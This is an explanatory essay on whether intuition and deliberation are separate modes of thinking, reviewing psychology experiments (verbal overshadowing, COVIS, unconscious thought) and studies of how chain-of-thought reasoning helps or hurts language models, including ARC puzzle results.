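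De Neys thinks correct intuitions come mostly from practice, since adults have spent years at school on sums and fractions, though he admits there is little direct evidence for this. These intuitions may also be cruder than they look. Some researchers suspect that people who quickly judge an argument valid are responding to surface features that usually accompany validity. In one two-response study, people whose first answer was right often couldn't justify it until they had had time to think.

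People can reach the same answer in different ways. De Neys gives the example of 3 × 10, which an adult knows at once and an eight-year-old works out as 10 + 10 + 10. His evidence counts against sorting answers into intuitive and deliberate ones, but not against sorting the ways of reaching them, which are what distinguish the modes.

A defender of exclusivity can always say that the deadline left time to deliberate. De Neys answers that harder memory tasks and shorter deadlines generally made no difference, but concedes that nobody could refute exclusivity outright, since no theory fixes when deliberation begins. The same problem affects the older evidence for exclusivity, which also came from deadlines and memory tasks.

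In their reply to De Neys, *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023) argue that some tasks do show exclusive responses, and that researchers on reasoning miss them because they record only what people choose. In a typical experiment on how people track others' beliefs, a character sees someone put an object in one place, and the object then moves while the character isn't watching. Three-year-olds often say that the character will look in the new place, but their eyes go to the old one, which is correct. When the character's mistake was about identity, such as taking one object for two, three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults all looked to the wrong place, while their spoken answers improved with age as usual. Low and colleagues call this a signature limit, a characteristic error that only one of the processes makes.

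This is better evidence for exclusivity than anything in the bat-and-ball literature, because adults have had decades to make the right answer a habit, and their eye movements still reflected the wrong one. But it concerns one specialised ability, so De Neys could accept it and still be right about arithmetic and logic, which people learn at school. Low and colleagues point out that even if practice can make any answer fast, the existing fast process may not be the one that learns it.

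The philosopher Aliya Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, thinks De Neys has refuted only an extreme claim. Intuition might produce both 10 cents and 5 cents, while settling on 5 takes deliberation. She recommends saying only that some answers are more likely to come from deliberation under certain conditions. Researchers need a claim of this kind because, to study the brain during deliberation, they must first decide which trials to count as deliberation. Her weaker claim fits the two-response data, in which corrections are rare but do happen. It also makes every comparison between intuitive and deliberative trials less certain, because some trials in each group will be misclassified.

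Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, objects to the whole method, arguing that researchers learn little about how a process works by itself from tasks in which another process interferes with it. People are slow to say "red" when the word GREEN is printed in red ink, but nobody concludes that they are bad at recognising colours. Likewise, someone who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem may be able to work out prices when no tempting answer gets in the way. Feiman thinks that De Neys's own model has the same flaw because it relies on conflicts between intuitions. If he is right, the bat-and-ball problem shows which answer people give when the processes conflict but not what either process could do alone, so neither side can use it to draw the boundary between the two.

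### Deliberation as intuition used repeatedly

Intuition and explicit reasoning may not be separate modes of thinking. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues, among them Smolensky and Hinton, proposed that people reason explicitly by applying pattern recognition to things they have made themselves, such as written numbers. Most adults see at a glance that 4 × 7 is 28 but can't do the same for 17 × 24, so they write the numbers in a layout that breaks the problem into smaller ones they can answer at a glance. Recognising each result they write down prompts the next step. With practice, people can imagine the marks instead of writing them.

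The philosopher Keith Frankish has extended this into a general account of deliberation. He holds that intuition generates every step. It produces words, numerals or diagrams, on paper or in the imagination, that break a problem into pieces intuition can solve. This explains why deliberation loads working memory, which has to hold the imagined marks, and why people can report their reasoning, since they remember the words. Deliberation would then be what he calls a virtual system, one that exists only through intuition and memory working together. Frankish agrees with De Neys that intuition can reach some of the answers people usually reach by deliberating, but not that it can reach all of them in a single step.

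The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber reach a similar view by asking what reasoning is for. They think reasoning is one more kind of intuition, about which reasons support which conclusions, and that people use it mainly to justify themselves and persuade others. The card problem offers some support, because people who choose the wrong cards defend their choice by appealing to the logic of the task. Evans and Stanovich know of no participant who has explained a wrong answer by naming the bias behind it, such as choosing the symbols that the rule mentions.

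A language model that writes a chain of thought works much as Rumelhart and colleagues describe, since the network that could have answered 408 at once also writes the 340 and reads it back. This shows that one network can be enough for both modes, at least in a machine, though the brain may be built differently. The comparison is imperfect because a model can reread its text exactly, whereas someone multiplying in their head can forget digits. The model has also learned from text in which people wrote out their steps, so its predictions depend heavily on other people's explicit reasoning.

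One objection to the one-engine view is that pattern recognition doesn't explain how people keep a supposition apart from their beliefs. Words may be part of the explanation. Someone who writes "suppose it's 10 cents" has labelled the line as a supposition, and can cross it out later without ever having believed it. But they still have to keep treating the line as a supposition, and the one-engine view attributes this to intuition without explaining how intuition does it.

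An experiment by Ted Ruffman and colleagues, which Low and colleagues cite against De Neys, is harder to reconcile with the one-engine view. Children watched a character called Ed form a false belief, then bet on which of two slides he would come down. Younger children bet everything on the wrong slide, although they had looked at the right one. If deliberation simply reuses what intuition supplies, their bets should have reflected the information that guided their gaze. Supporters of the one-engine view can answer that intuition consists of many processes, only some of which produce results that people can put into words. This is plausible, given how much tacit knowledge people have, but it means giving up the single engine for a collection of them.

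### What would tell one mode from two

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a separate mode. If modes differ in their steps and representations, a network uses one mode when it answers 408 immediately and another when it writes out the sum. Single-process theorists don't deny this, since they accept that some answers take more deliberation than others, but they dispute whether the difference is one of kind. In transformers it looks like a matter of degree, because a very short chain of thought adds little to what the network can compute and a longer one adds more.

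Whether some answers require deliberation doesn't establish how many mechanisms thinking uses. A transformer that can't track five cups through a long enough list of swaps in one pass can do it by writing out the steps, so a single mechanism can reach some answers only slowly. A memory task that disrupts slow answers but not fast ones doesn't settle the question either, since a single mechanism working in several rounds also needs to store its intermediate results. Brain scans are similarly inconclusive. Evans and Stanovich cite studies in which areas at the front of the brain become active when people override a believable conclusion, but holding words in mind would also activate extra areas.

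To show that deliberation and intuition are separate modes of thinking, researchers would need evidence that people can still deliberate after losing the intuitions that deliberation is supposedly made of. Finding someone who could no longer immediately see that 4 × 7 is 28 but could still work out 17 × 24 wouldn't be enough, because that person might get 28 by counting, and counting relies on recognising what comes after 27. Researchers would have to find someone who had lost all of these abilities and could still calculate, and such a person may not exist.

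A more practical test is whether the brain areas that serve intuition become less active when deliberation takes over. The one-engine view predicts that they stay active, since they do the work in both cases. Evans and Stanovich cite a review by the psychologist Matthew Lieberman reporting that areas serving the two kinds of processing can inhibit each other, and studies of category learning also point to competing brain systems. This is the best evidence so far that some intuitive and deliberate processes use different mechanisms. But it covers particular tasks, and *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, another reply to De Neys, concludes that researchers must test empirically how far each process has the features of either system.

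Mistakes could also help distinguish the two views. If deliberation is a chain of recognitions, people should err most often at the steps they find hardest to recognize at a glance, such as 7 × 8, and a whole calculation should be about as reliable as its steps allow. If a separate system applied rules by their form alone, 7 × 8 should be no harder than 5 × 5. People do find familiar content easier, as the card problem shows, which fits the chain of recognitions better. Researchers could test this directly in a language model by switching off the parts that supply 4 × 7 = 28, as Yang and colleagues did with the attention heads for letter patterns, and seeing whether the written calculation fails too.

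## When explicit thinking makes performance worse

Writing out the steps usually lets people do more than they can at a glance, as we would expect if deliberation is a chain of quick recognitions. But psychologists have also found tasks on which people do worse when they describe what they saw, look for rules or explain their answers. This looks like interference between the two modes, though the evidence is solid on some tasks and has not held up on others.

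### Describing a face

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a short video of a staged bank robbery. Twenty minutes later some participants spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of a line-up of eight photographs. Those who had described him identified him correctly 25 percentage points less often. This effect is known as verbal overshadowing.

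Other laboratories found smaller effects or none. To settle the matter, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in ten countries with the original video and line-up. In the first round, they mistakenly had participants describe the robber straight after the film and then do a crossword for 20 minutes before the line-up, which is closer to another of the 1990 experiments. After one laboratory noticed the error, 22 laboratories ran the study again in the intended order.

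| Order after the film | Loss in 1990 | Loss in the replication (95% interval) | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| description, crossword, line-up | 22 points | 4.0 points (0.9 to 7.2) | 31 |
| crossword, description, line-up | 25 points | 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5) | 22 |

When participants did the crossword before describing the robber, all 22 laboratories found a loss in recognition. When they wrote the description first, the loss was too small for any single laboratory to distinguish from zero and appeared only in the pooled results. Swapping the tasks changes both the wait before the description and the wait between the description and the line-up, so the experiment can't show which wait matters. The difference is relevant to police work because witnesses often describe a robber some time after the crime but seldom see a line-up immediately afterwards.

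It's also unclear how much of the loss is a loss of memory, because people who have just struggled to describe a face may become reluctant to pick anyone. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* (Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 2,000 people, half of whom saw a line-up without the culprit. Among the younger participants, describing the culprit cut correct identifications from 60.4% to 44%, but it also cut the estimated chance of picking an innocent suspect from 5.6% to 3.1%. If culprits and innocent suspects were equally common, there would be about 11 correct identifications for each false one without a description, and about 14 with one. Among people over 60, the ratio was about six to one either way. The ability to tell the culprit from the others didn't fall significantly in either group. An earlier study with the same timing, by Brent Wilson and colleagues,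 did find a fall, so caution probably explains much of the loss but perhaps not all of it.

Describing a face can even help people recognise it later. Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, review experiments in which people describe each face in a series as soon as it disappears. After a short break, they recognise the faces better than people who count backwards instead.

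### Looking for rules and explaining exceptions

In an early experiment on artificial grammars, Reber (1976) told some participants that the letter strings they were memorising followed rules and that they should try to find them. They learned the strings more slowly than people who only memorised them, and were worse at judging whether new strings followed the rules. Several later experiments, including those of Dulany and colleagues, found no such difference. In 1980, Reber and his colleagues reported that looking for rules helped when they laid the strings out so that the structure was easy to see. Fallshore and Schooler (1993), in *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artificial Grammar Tasks*, found that people were worse at judging new strings after putting what they had learned into words.

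Unlike hunting for a rule, explaining is something teachers recommend, and it often improves learning. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, suspected that it helps by making people look for broad patterns, and so should hurt when the patterns have exceptions. They had 240 people learn which of ten imaginary vehicles were called "Dax" and which "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so participants could memorise all ten labels. Each also had a feature suited to a hot or a cold climate. For half the participants, climate always predicted the label, and for the other half, two of the ten vehicles broke the pattern. After each answer, participants saw the right label, then either explained it aloud or said whatever they were thinking.

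When the pattern had exceptions, the explainers took longer to learn the labels. The difference was 0.38 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to medium. After 15 rounds, 52% of the explainers had not yet labeled all ten vehicles without a mistake, compared with 25% of those thinking aloud. When the pattern had no exceptions, explaining did no harm and may have helped slightly. A second experiment, in which participants learned which of ten people often gave to charity, had the same result, with a somewhat larger difference in the number of errors (0.54 standard deviations).

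Both groups in the first experiment were talking, so speech alone didn't cause the harm. The explainers remembered the climate pattern better and the colours worse. The pattern they had learned was real and held for eight out of ten vehicles.

### Do a verbal and an implicit system compete?

The psychologist Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed in 1998 that this kind of interference is built into the brain. Their theory, COVIS (short for "competition between verbal and implicit systems"), describes how people learn to sort things into categories. The verbal system picks a rule, holds it in working memory, and tries another when the rule fails. The implicit system gradually links regions of what the person perceives to responses, and depends on a reward signal soon after each correct answer. Both systems produce an answer every time, and the person gives the one with more weight, which at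 first usually comes from the verbal system.

Researchers usually test COVIS with striped discs that vary in stripe thickness and tilt. In a rule-based task, discs with thin stripes go in one category and discs with thick stripes in the other. In an information-integration task, the category depends on both features together, so a disc might belong in the first category if its tilt is large relative to its stripe thickness. People can learn to sort these discs but find it hard to explain how, because tilt and thickness have no common unit. COVIS predicts that they will keep trying one-feature rules for too long.

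It also predicts that an additional memory task will mostly hurt rule-based learning, while a delay before feedback will mostly hurt the other kind. Ashby's group and their collaborators reported both effects.

Ben Newell, John Dunn and Michael Kalish objected that one system could produce the same results. If both tasks draw on a single pool of attention but the diagonal task is harder, taking away some attention might lower the score on the easy task from 90% to 89% and on the hard one from 80% to 65%, which would look as though only one system had been affected. They recommended comparing all the conditions at once. If one quantity drives both tasks, a condition that raises the score on one should never lower it on the other, so the scores should lie on a single rising curve when plotted against each other.

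In 2010 Newell and colleagues applied this test to an experiment by Dagmar Zeithamova and Todd Maddox on memory load. Two quantities had seemed necessary to explain the original data, but one was enough for three new versions of the experiment. One was also enough for the original data after Newell's team excluded people who hadn't learned the categories or had neglected the memory task. In 2012, however, the team confirmed that delayed feedback hurt the diagonal task in a way that one quantity couldn't explain. This happened only when the screen showed something similar to the discs during the delay. The effect went away with a less similar pattern, so the delay might matter because new stripes interfere with the memory of the old ones.

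Ashby replied that such plots can't show how many systems there are, since two systems might vary together across a set of conditions. That is fair, but it also means that a one-curve result neither refutes nor supports COVIS.

If explicit thinking interferes with learning the diagonal task, keeping the verbal system busy should help people learn it. Vincent Filoteo and colleagues reported this effect in 2010. Newell and colleagues replied in 2013 that Filoteo's memory task had also given people more time between trials, and that extra time alone improved learning. If so, part of the apparent benefit of thinking less came from the extra time.

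### Better choices without thinking

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made a much bolder claim, arguing that unconscious thought beats deliberation on complex choices. In a 2004 study, people read 48 statements about four apartments, for four seconds each. Some then deliberated about which apartment was best, while others did a distracting task, and the distracted group chose better. In a 2006 study in *Science*, people chose between four cars. When they had 12 facts about each car, about 60% of the distracted group chose the best one, compared with only about a quarter of those who had spent four minutes thinking. Dijksterhuis and colleagues concluded that people should think about simple purchases and leave complicated ones to the unconscious.

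Unconscious thought isn't needed to explain the result. People may form an impression of each car while reading about it. The distracted group may have kept that impression, while four minutes of forced thinking may have spoiled it for the others. John Payne and colleagues found in 2008 that people who could stop deliberating when they liked did at least as well as the distracted group.

Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison with 399 people and found no advantage for distraction. They also reviewed the earlier experiments and found that the advantage came from small studies, where chance differences between groups are large. With 20 people in each group and no real effect, the distracted group will still beat the other by 20 percentage points or more in about 13% of experiments. With 200 in each group, this almost never happens. If journals mostly publish experiments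 that find a difference, the literature will show an effect even if there isn't one. A 2011 review co-written by Dijksterhuis had pooled 92 studies and found a modest advantage for distraction, but pooling doesn't remove this bias.

The verbal overshadowing effect shrank when many laboratories tested it, but one of its two forms held up. The unconscious thought effect did not hold up, so it would be a mistake to treat the two as combined evidence that deliberation is harmful.

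### Experts who stop to reflect

Hubert Dreyfus made the broadest claim about skill, that experts who go back to thinking about the steps perform like beginners again. He and his brother Stuart described learning as moving from the novice, who follows rules, to the expert, who sees what to do and does it. One of his examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who became unable to make easy throws to first base when he had time to think but could still make difficult ones when he didn't. Dreyfus also described an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding numbers read out at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker player.

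The chess result shows that strong players can choose good moves with much of their attention elsewhere. It doesn't show that thinking would have made Kaplan play worse, and there is evidence that it wouldn't have. In 2012 Jerad Moxley and colleagues compared the first move tournament players mentioned with the move they chose after five minutes' thought. Experts and weaker players both improved on their first idea, on both easy and hard problems.

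Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, disputes this view in *Thought in Action* (2016), arguing that experts often think about what they are doing and perform better as a result. Dancers, for example, attend to their movements to improve them. On her account, Knoblauch's trouble may have come from anxiety, and thinking about his arm may have been a symptom rather than the cause.

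Some experiments do support Dreyfus. Sian Beilock and colleagues (2002) had footballers dribble a ball through a row of cones while either listening for a particular word or reporting, whenever a tone sounded, which side of the foot had last touched the ball. The experienced players were slower when attending to their feet, and the novices were slower when listening for the word. When the experienced players used their weaker foot, they too did better attending to it.

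Montero replies that such tasks make experts attend to something they would never normally think about. No footballer needs to remember which side of the foot touched the ball last. This limits what the study shows, since thinking about where the defender is going or how tight to make a turn might do no harm. But it does show that some kinds of attention hurt a practised skill while helping an unpractised one. The stumbling pianist is therefore a realistic case if the pianist starts thinking about individual fingers.

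### Language models on the same tasks

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested the language models of the time on six tasks in which psychologists had reported that verbal thinking makes people perform worse. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4o when it answers immediately and when it writes out its reasoning first.

| Task | What had harmed people | GPT-4o, immediate answer | GPT-4o, chain of thought |
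|---|---|---|---|
| judge letter strings from a hidden grammar | putting the pattern into words | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| find the same person among five faces | describing the face | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| learn ten vehicles' labels, with exceptions | explaining the labels | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| notice that two statements contradict each other | explaining how both could be true | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| match the water levels in two tilted cups | reasoning in words instead of imagining the tilt | 38% | 40% |
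| choose the best of four apartments | deliberating | 80% | 87% |

Chain of thought also hurt models other than GPT-4o on the first three tasks. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on the grammars with and without a chain of thought, and seven did worse with it. All six models they tested on faces also did worse, though one of those drops was small enough to be chance. The largest reported drop, from 94.0% to 57.7%, is between GPT-4o answering immediately and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so it may partly reflect other differences between the two models.

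On the other three tasks, a chain of thought had mixed effects or helped. On the contradiction task, the models had seen plenty of formal logic in training, while the people in the original experiment had no training in it. The two models that did best without a chain of thought, from Google and Anthropic, did somewhat worse with one. Liu and colleagues doubt that the models have anything like a sense of how a tilting cup feels that verbal reasoning could displace. The model could still read the statements about the apartments while it reasoned, so it could add up the good and bad points. Given the failed replications, it isn't clear that deliberation harms people on the apartment task either.

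The vehicles are the most informative case because the cause of the failure is visible. In this version, each vehicle had its own licence plate and the feedback from earlier rounds stayed in the text, so a model could get everything right by looking up the plate. When GPT-4o answered immediately, it was perfect by the second or third round. With a chain of thought, it stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten, the number that fitted the general pattern. The harm disappeared when Liu and colleagues firmly told it to match the plates. Matching plates is also an explicit procedure, so the model failed because it used its steps to look for a general rule, much as the people who explained did, and not because it reasoned in steps.

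The gap was harder to close on the grammars. Prompts that steered the models towards the statistics of the strings only narrowed it. A more elaborate method, in which GPT-4o explored several lines of reasoning, scored 64.55% and didn't close it either.

To test whether psychology had helped them find failures, Liu and colleagues compared their results with 378 published comparisons of models with and without a chain of thought. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons, and none showed as large an average drop in performance as their six tasks. This is good evidence that human failures are a useful guide to where models might fail, although half of the human failures didn't appear in models.

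### What newer models do

In models released since 2024, the harm has become smaller and more scattered, but it hasn't disappeared. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked newer models 100 questions that people find trivial, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an office across the street. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. The changes were much larger on some kinds of question. Both models gained over 25 points on questions about what somebody means socially, but GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on everyday physics and Claude lost 20 on the scope of words. Each kind has only five questions, so a single question can change the score by 20 points.

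Someone who hears "some students passed" normally infers that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if they had. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models what the speaker believed, and changed only how long the model reasoned. In 30 of 40 open models, more reasoning led to a more literal reading of "some", "or" or both. Qwen3-32B gave the everyday reading of "some" 51 points less often with more reasoning, and GPT-5 gave it 21 points less often at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. DeepSeek-V4 showed the opposite trend. But many models got better with more reasoning at inferences that depend on context, such as working out that "I wore gloves" is an answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?"

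The amount of reasoning also matters. With Qwen3-8B, a limit of 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) made the everyday reading of "some" 37 points more common than with no reasoning, while a limit of 1,024 made it 22 points less common. The model first reasoned toward the everyday reading, then against it. The literal reading is correct in a logic exam but usually wrong in conversation.

Explicit reasoning can also hurt performance on problems that clearly suit working in steps. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of several open models after each step and made them answer from there. The models often had the right answer early and lost it later. On one set of maths problems with pictures, VL-Rethinker scored 70.5% with no written reasoning and 73.0% with all of it. It would have scored 84.9% if it had always stopped at the first point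 where its answer was right.

Nobody could stop a model at the right point in practice, because finding that point requires the answer key. The figure also overstates the benefit of stopping early, since a model that often changes its answer will be right at some point by luck. However, Caldarella and colleagues found that models lost a correct answer more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where it is easier to be right by luck. Of the 4,842 cases they examined, most involved faulty logic or a misread picture, and few involved arithmetic. Even so, models usually did better with the full reasoning than with none. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that when reasoning models go back over an answer, they mostly confirm it.

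Some newer models are less accurate on small letter tasks when they think explicitly. In *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, 95.2% of the time without thinking and 88.6% with it. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on the tasks it already did nearly perfectly.

Overriding an intuitive response can also help. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) had models pair words about careers and families with names like Ben and Julia, and scored how closely the pairings followed the stereotype, from 0 (no bias) to 1 (complete bias). Reasoning cut Claude's score from 0.59 to 0.18, and a GPT reasoning model scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for a model without reasoning. Reasoning made no significant difference for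 Gemini or Llama.

Apsel and Jones had expected this from the grammar results. Stereotypes and letter patterns both come from learning what tends to occur together, so reasoning might disturb both. But reasoning didn't weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative association of "cause", a neutral word that usually appears near bad things like damage or illness. So reasoning doesn't simply switch off what a model has learned from statistics. A likelier explanation is that some models were trained to avoid stereotypes, and the written steps gave them a chance to detect one.

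### Where the harm comes from

Besides caution, Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, consider two explanations of verbal overshadowing. The first is that people later rely on their own description, which is less accurate than what they saw. This fits an experiment in which the harm was greatest when people had to fill 25 lines about a face, even if they were guessing. The second is that describing something makes people look feature by feature, and they carry this way of looking over to the next task. This fits the finding that describing a car made people worse at recognising a face they had also seen, since a bad description of the car can't have corrupted their memory of the face.

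Both are mismatches, either between the words and the thing remembered or between the way of thinking that words encourage and the one the task requires. Mismatch also accounts for the vehicles, where explaining makes people look for a broad pattern when the answer lies in ten separate facts. It accounts for the reading of "some" too, if long reasoning pushes a model towards logic when the speaker is only chatting. It doesn't account for a model that solves a maths problem and then abandons the right answer after more reasoning. Words and symbols suit that task, but every further step is another chance to go wrong.

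It is easy to find a mismatch after the harm has occurred, so the best evidence comes from studies that predicted who would be harmed. Schooler and Joseph Melcher had people taste a wine, describe it or do something else, and then try to pick it out from others. They expected describing the wine to harm recognition only in people whose palate was better than their vocabulary. It did so in regular drinkers with no training, but not in people who rarely drank wine or in trained experts. Experts may differ from other drinkers in other ways, as Chin and Schooler point out, so in a later study Melcher and Schooler trained their own participants to recognise mushrooms. Some practised seeing the differences, and others learned the concepts for describing them. Describing a mushroom then made the first group worse at recognising it and the second group better.

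Giving people better words helped them, which should not have happened if explicit and tacit modes were rivals in principle. The COVIS model comes closest to describing a rivalry built into the brain, but even there the verbal system hinders performance only when no simple rule fits. Putting things into words does interfere with performance, and how much depends on what the words leave out. Most people's descriptions of faces leave out nearly everything that distinguishes one face from another, and nobody has yet found a short course that changes that.

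## What the two modes achieve together

Learning better words for mushrooms stopped people's descriptions from hindering them. The experiment didn't test whether a good eye and a good vocabulary together work better than either one alone. Testing that requires a score for each mode alone and one for both together.

Suppose the better mode solves *a* per cent of the problems on its own, the other solves *b* per cent, and the pair solves *c* per cent. The pair is complementary if *c* is greater than *a*. If combining them means choosing between two finished answers, the pair can't solve more than *a* + *b* per cent, or 100 if the sum is larger. It reaches that ceiling only if no problem falls to both modes and the choice is always right. A useful measure is therefore

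$$\text{share of the possible gain} = \frac{c - a}{\min(a + b,\ 100) - a}.$$

In the earlier example, intuition solved 70 of 100 problems, calculation solved 60, and someone who always knew which to trust solved 90. Perfect choosing therefore solved 20 of the 30 problems that intuition missed, or two thirds of the possible gain.

### Programs and direct predictions on the same puzzles

Researchers rarely measure all three scores under equal conditions. One study that did so used ARC, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test how well a machine can learn a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver must work out the rule and produce the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, with every cell right. In a simple puzzle, each "before" grid might contain several shapes, and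 the "after" grid might show the largest one in red.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained one kind of network to solve the puzzles in two ways. One version writes a short computer program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid, and a computer then runs the program on the new grid. The other writes out the answer grid directly, without stating any rule. Both versions started from the same language model, with eight billion weights, and trained on the same 100,000 artificial puzzles, which a larger language model had made by varying 100 solutions that people wrote by hand. Differences in design or training material therefore can't explain a difference in which puzzles the two versions solve.

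On 400 puzzles, with two tries at each, the programs solved 18.78% and direct prediction solved 15.25%. Combined, they solved 26.50%. The most they could have solved together was the sum of their separate scores, 34.03%, so the combination got about half of the possible gain over the programs alone.

The rule for combining them is short:

1. Have the network write up to 2,048 programs.
2. Keep the programs that reproduce all the examples exactly.
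3. If any are left, pick one of them at random and use its answer.
4. If none are left, use the direct prediction.

Programs are tried first because running them on the puzzle's examples can reveal a bad one, whereas nothing in the puzzle shows whether a directly predicted grid is right. But direct prediction always gives some answer.

Under this rule, a program can fit every example and still be wrong. Suppose the task is to colour the largest shape red, and in every example that shape is also the leftmost. A program that colours the leftmost shape red fits the examples, then fails on a new grid where the largest shape is on the right. The direct prediction might have been correct, but it isn't used when a program fits the examples. Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong in this way. In about half of those cases, most of the fitting programs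 still gave the right answer, so a majority vote would have corrected the mistake.

About half of the puzzles that direct prediction solved added nothing to the combined score. On 400 puzzles, the programs solved about 75, direct prediction solved 61 and the pair solved 106, so direct prediction added about 31. Its other 30 or so solutions added nothing because a program had already solved the puzzle or because a wrong program kept the correct answer from being used. If the two methods' successes were unrelated, the programs would have solved only about 11 of the 61 puzzles that direct prediction solved. Some puzzles are probably easier for both methods.

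Two networks that used the same method would also beat a single network, because networks solve slightly different puzzles even if they differ only in the random numbers that training starts from. To rule this out as the explanation for the gain, Li and colleagues trained many networks of each kind from different random starts. Networks that wrote programs tended to solve the same puzzles as each other, and so did networks that predicted directly, but the two groups solved different ones. Chance would produce this pattern less than 0.4% of the time. They ran this check on weaker networks, whose training puzzles came from a cheaper language model, so it is better evidence that the methods differ than it is for any exact figure.

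Programs did better on counting, exact computation and puzzles that combine several ideas, while direct prediction did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

However, the study is more a comparison of intuition alone with intuition whose guesses are programs that a computer can test than a contest between intuition and symbolic reasoning. The network doesn't derive the programs step by step. It guesses 2,048 of them, and the only explicit parts of the process are the programs themselves and the check against the examples. The comparison was also uneven because direct prediction considered far fewer candidates.

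Li and colleagues then scaled up both methods with more training puzzles and more programs per puzzle. They also trained the direct predictor briefly on each new puzzle's examples before it answered.

| System | Programs | Direct prediction | Combined | Ceiling | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first version | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% | 34.0% | 51% |
| 200,000 training puzzles | 30.5% | 29.8% | 43.3% | 60.3% | 43% |
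| 400,000 training puzzles | 38.0% | 39.3% | 54.4% | 77.3% | 40% |

The largest system solved nearly as many puzzles as the average person, who solves 60.2%, but far fewer than the best people, who solve nearly 98%. It did better than people on the puzzles they found hardest and worse on the ones they found easiest. As both methods improved, combining them achieved a smaller share of the possible gain. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since two methods that each solve 40% of the puzzles will solve more of the same ones than two that each solve 15%.

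Li and colleagues point out that, in theory, the gap between the methods should close, because a large enough network with unlimited training could learn to predict any program's output. People who favour a single mode and people who don't disagree mainly about whether one learned network will absorb such combinations in practice.

### Where ARC stands in late 2026

The original puzzles soon stopped being hard. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report from the foundation that runs a yearly contest on the puzzles, says that every top entry at the end of 2024 combined the two methods, and that the best entry using only one scored around 40%. The next edition, ARC-AGI-2, left out puzzles that a computer could solve by trying every possibility, and its puzzles usually combine two or more rules. The best contest score in 2025 was 24%, by an entry called NVARC. It predicted grids directly instead of writing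 programs, and trained on each puzzle's examples as it went, so winning that year did not require combining the two methods.

Scores rose very quickly in 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, that three other teams passed 85%, and that the gains came through symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. Simon Frieder's system, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It runs several copies of a language model, each of which writes and tests programs in a separate workspace. A further step inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. The 2024 entries used one network to write programs and another to answer directly, with a fixed rule for choosing between them, whereas in Frieder's system a single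 language model does both jobs and goes back and forth between them.

That makes complementarity harder to measure, because there are no longer two separate scores to compare with the combined one. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, come closest to measuring it, using open models on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC's network, which predicts grids directly, averaged 28.96%, rising to 33.06% after more training and better scheduling. A reasoning model that thinks at length, answers, and then writes a program and checks it on the examples scored 44.03%. A larger model with a program-checking tool scored 56.67%.

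The 44.03% is only slightly higher than the 42.36% that the ARC Prize Foundation measured for the same reasoning model with no time limit, before Nguyen and Trinh trained it further. The contest allows twelve hours on modest hardware, so most of what their procedure achieved was to recover the accuracy lost to the time limit, and their programs were only one part of that procedure. However, they found that a program that passes the check gives a second answer that is usually right, which is useful in a contest that allows two attempts.

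Nicky Case and Nora Danger also attempted a clean comparison, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They built a solver with no neural network that searches for the shortest program that explains the examples. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and Case and Danger conclude that neural and symbolic methods together beat either alone. The 13.33% comes from a different set of puzzles, so it can't be used as a ceiling. The gain over NVARC is also small. Nguyen and Trinh measured an average of 28.96% for that network, with a standard deviation of about two points across identical runs. A single run at 31.53% could therefore reflect either a modest real gain or luck.

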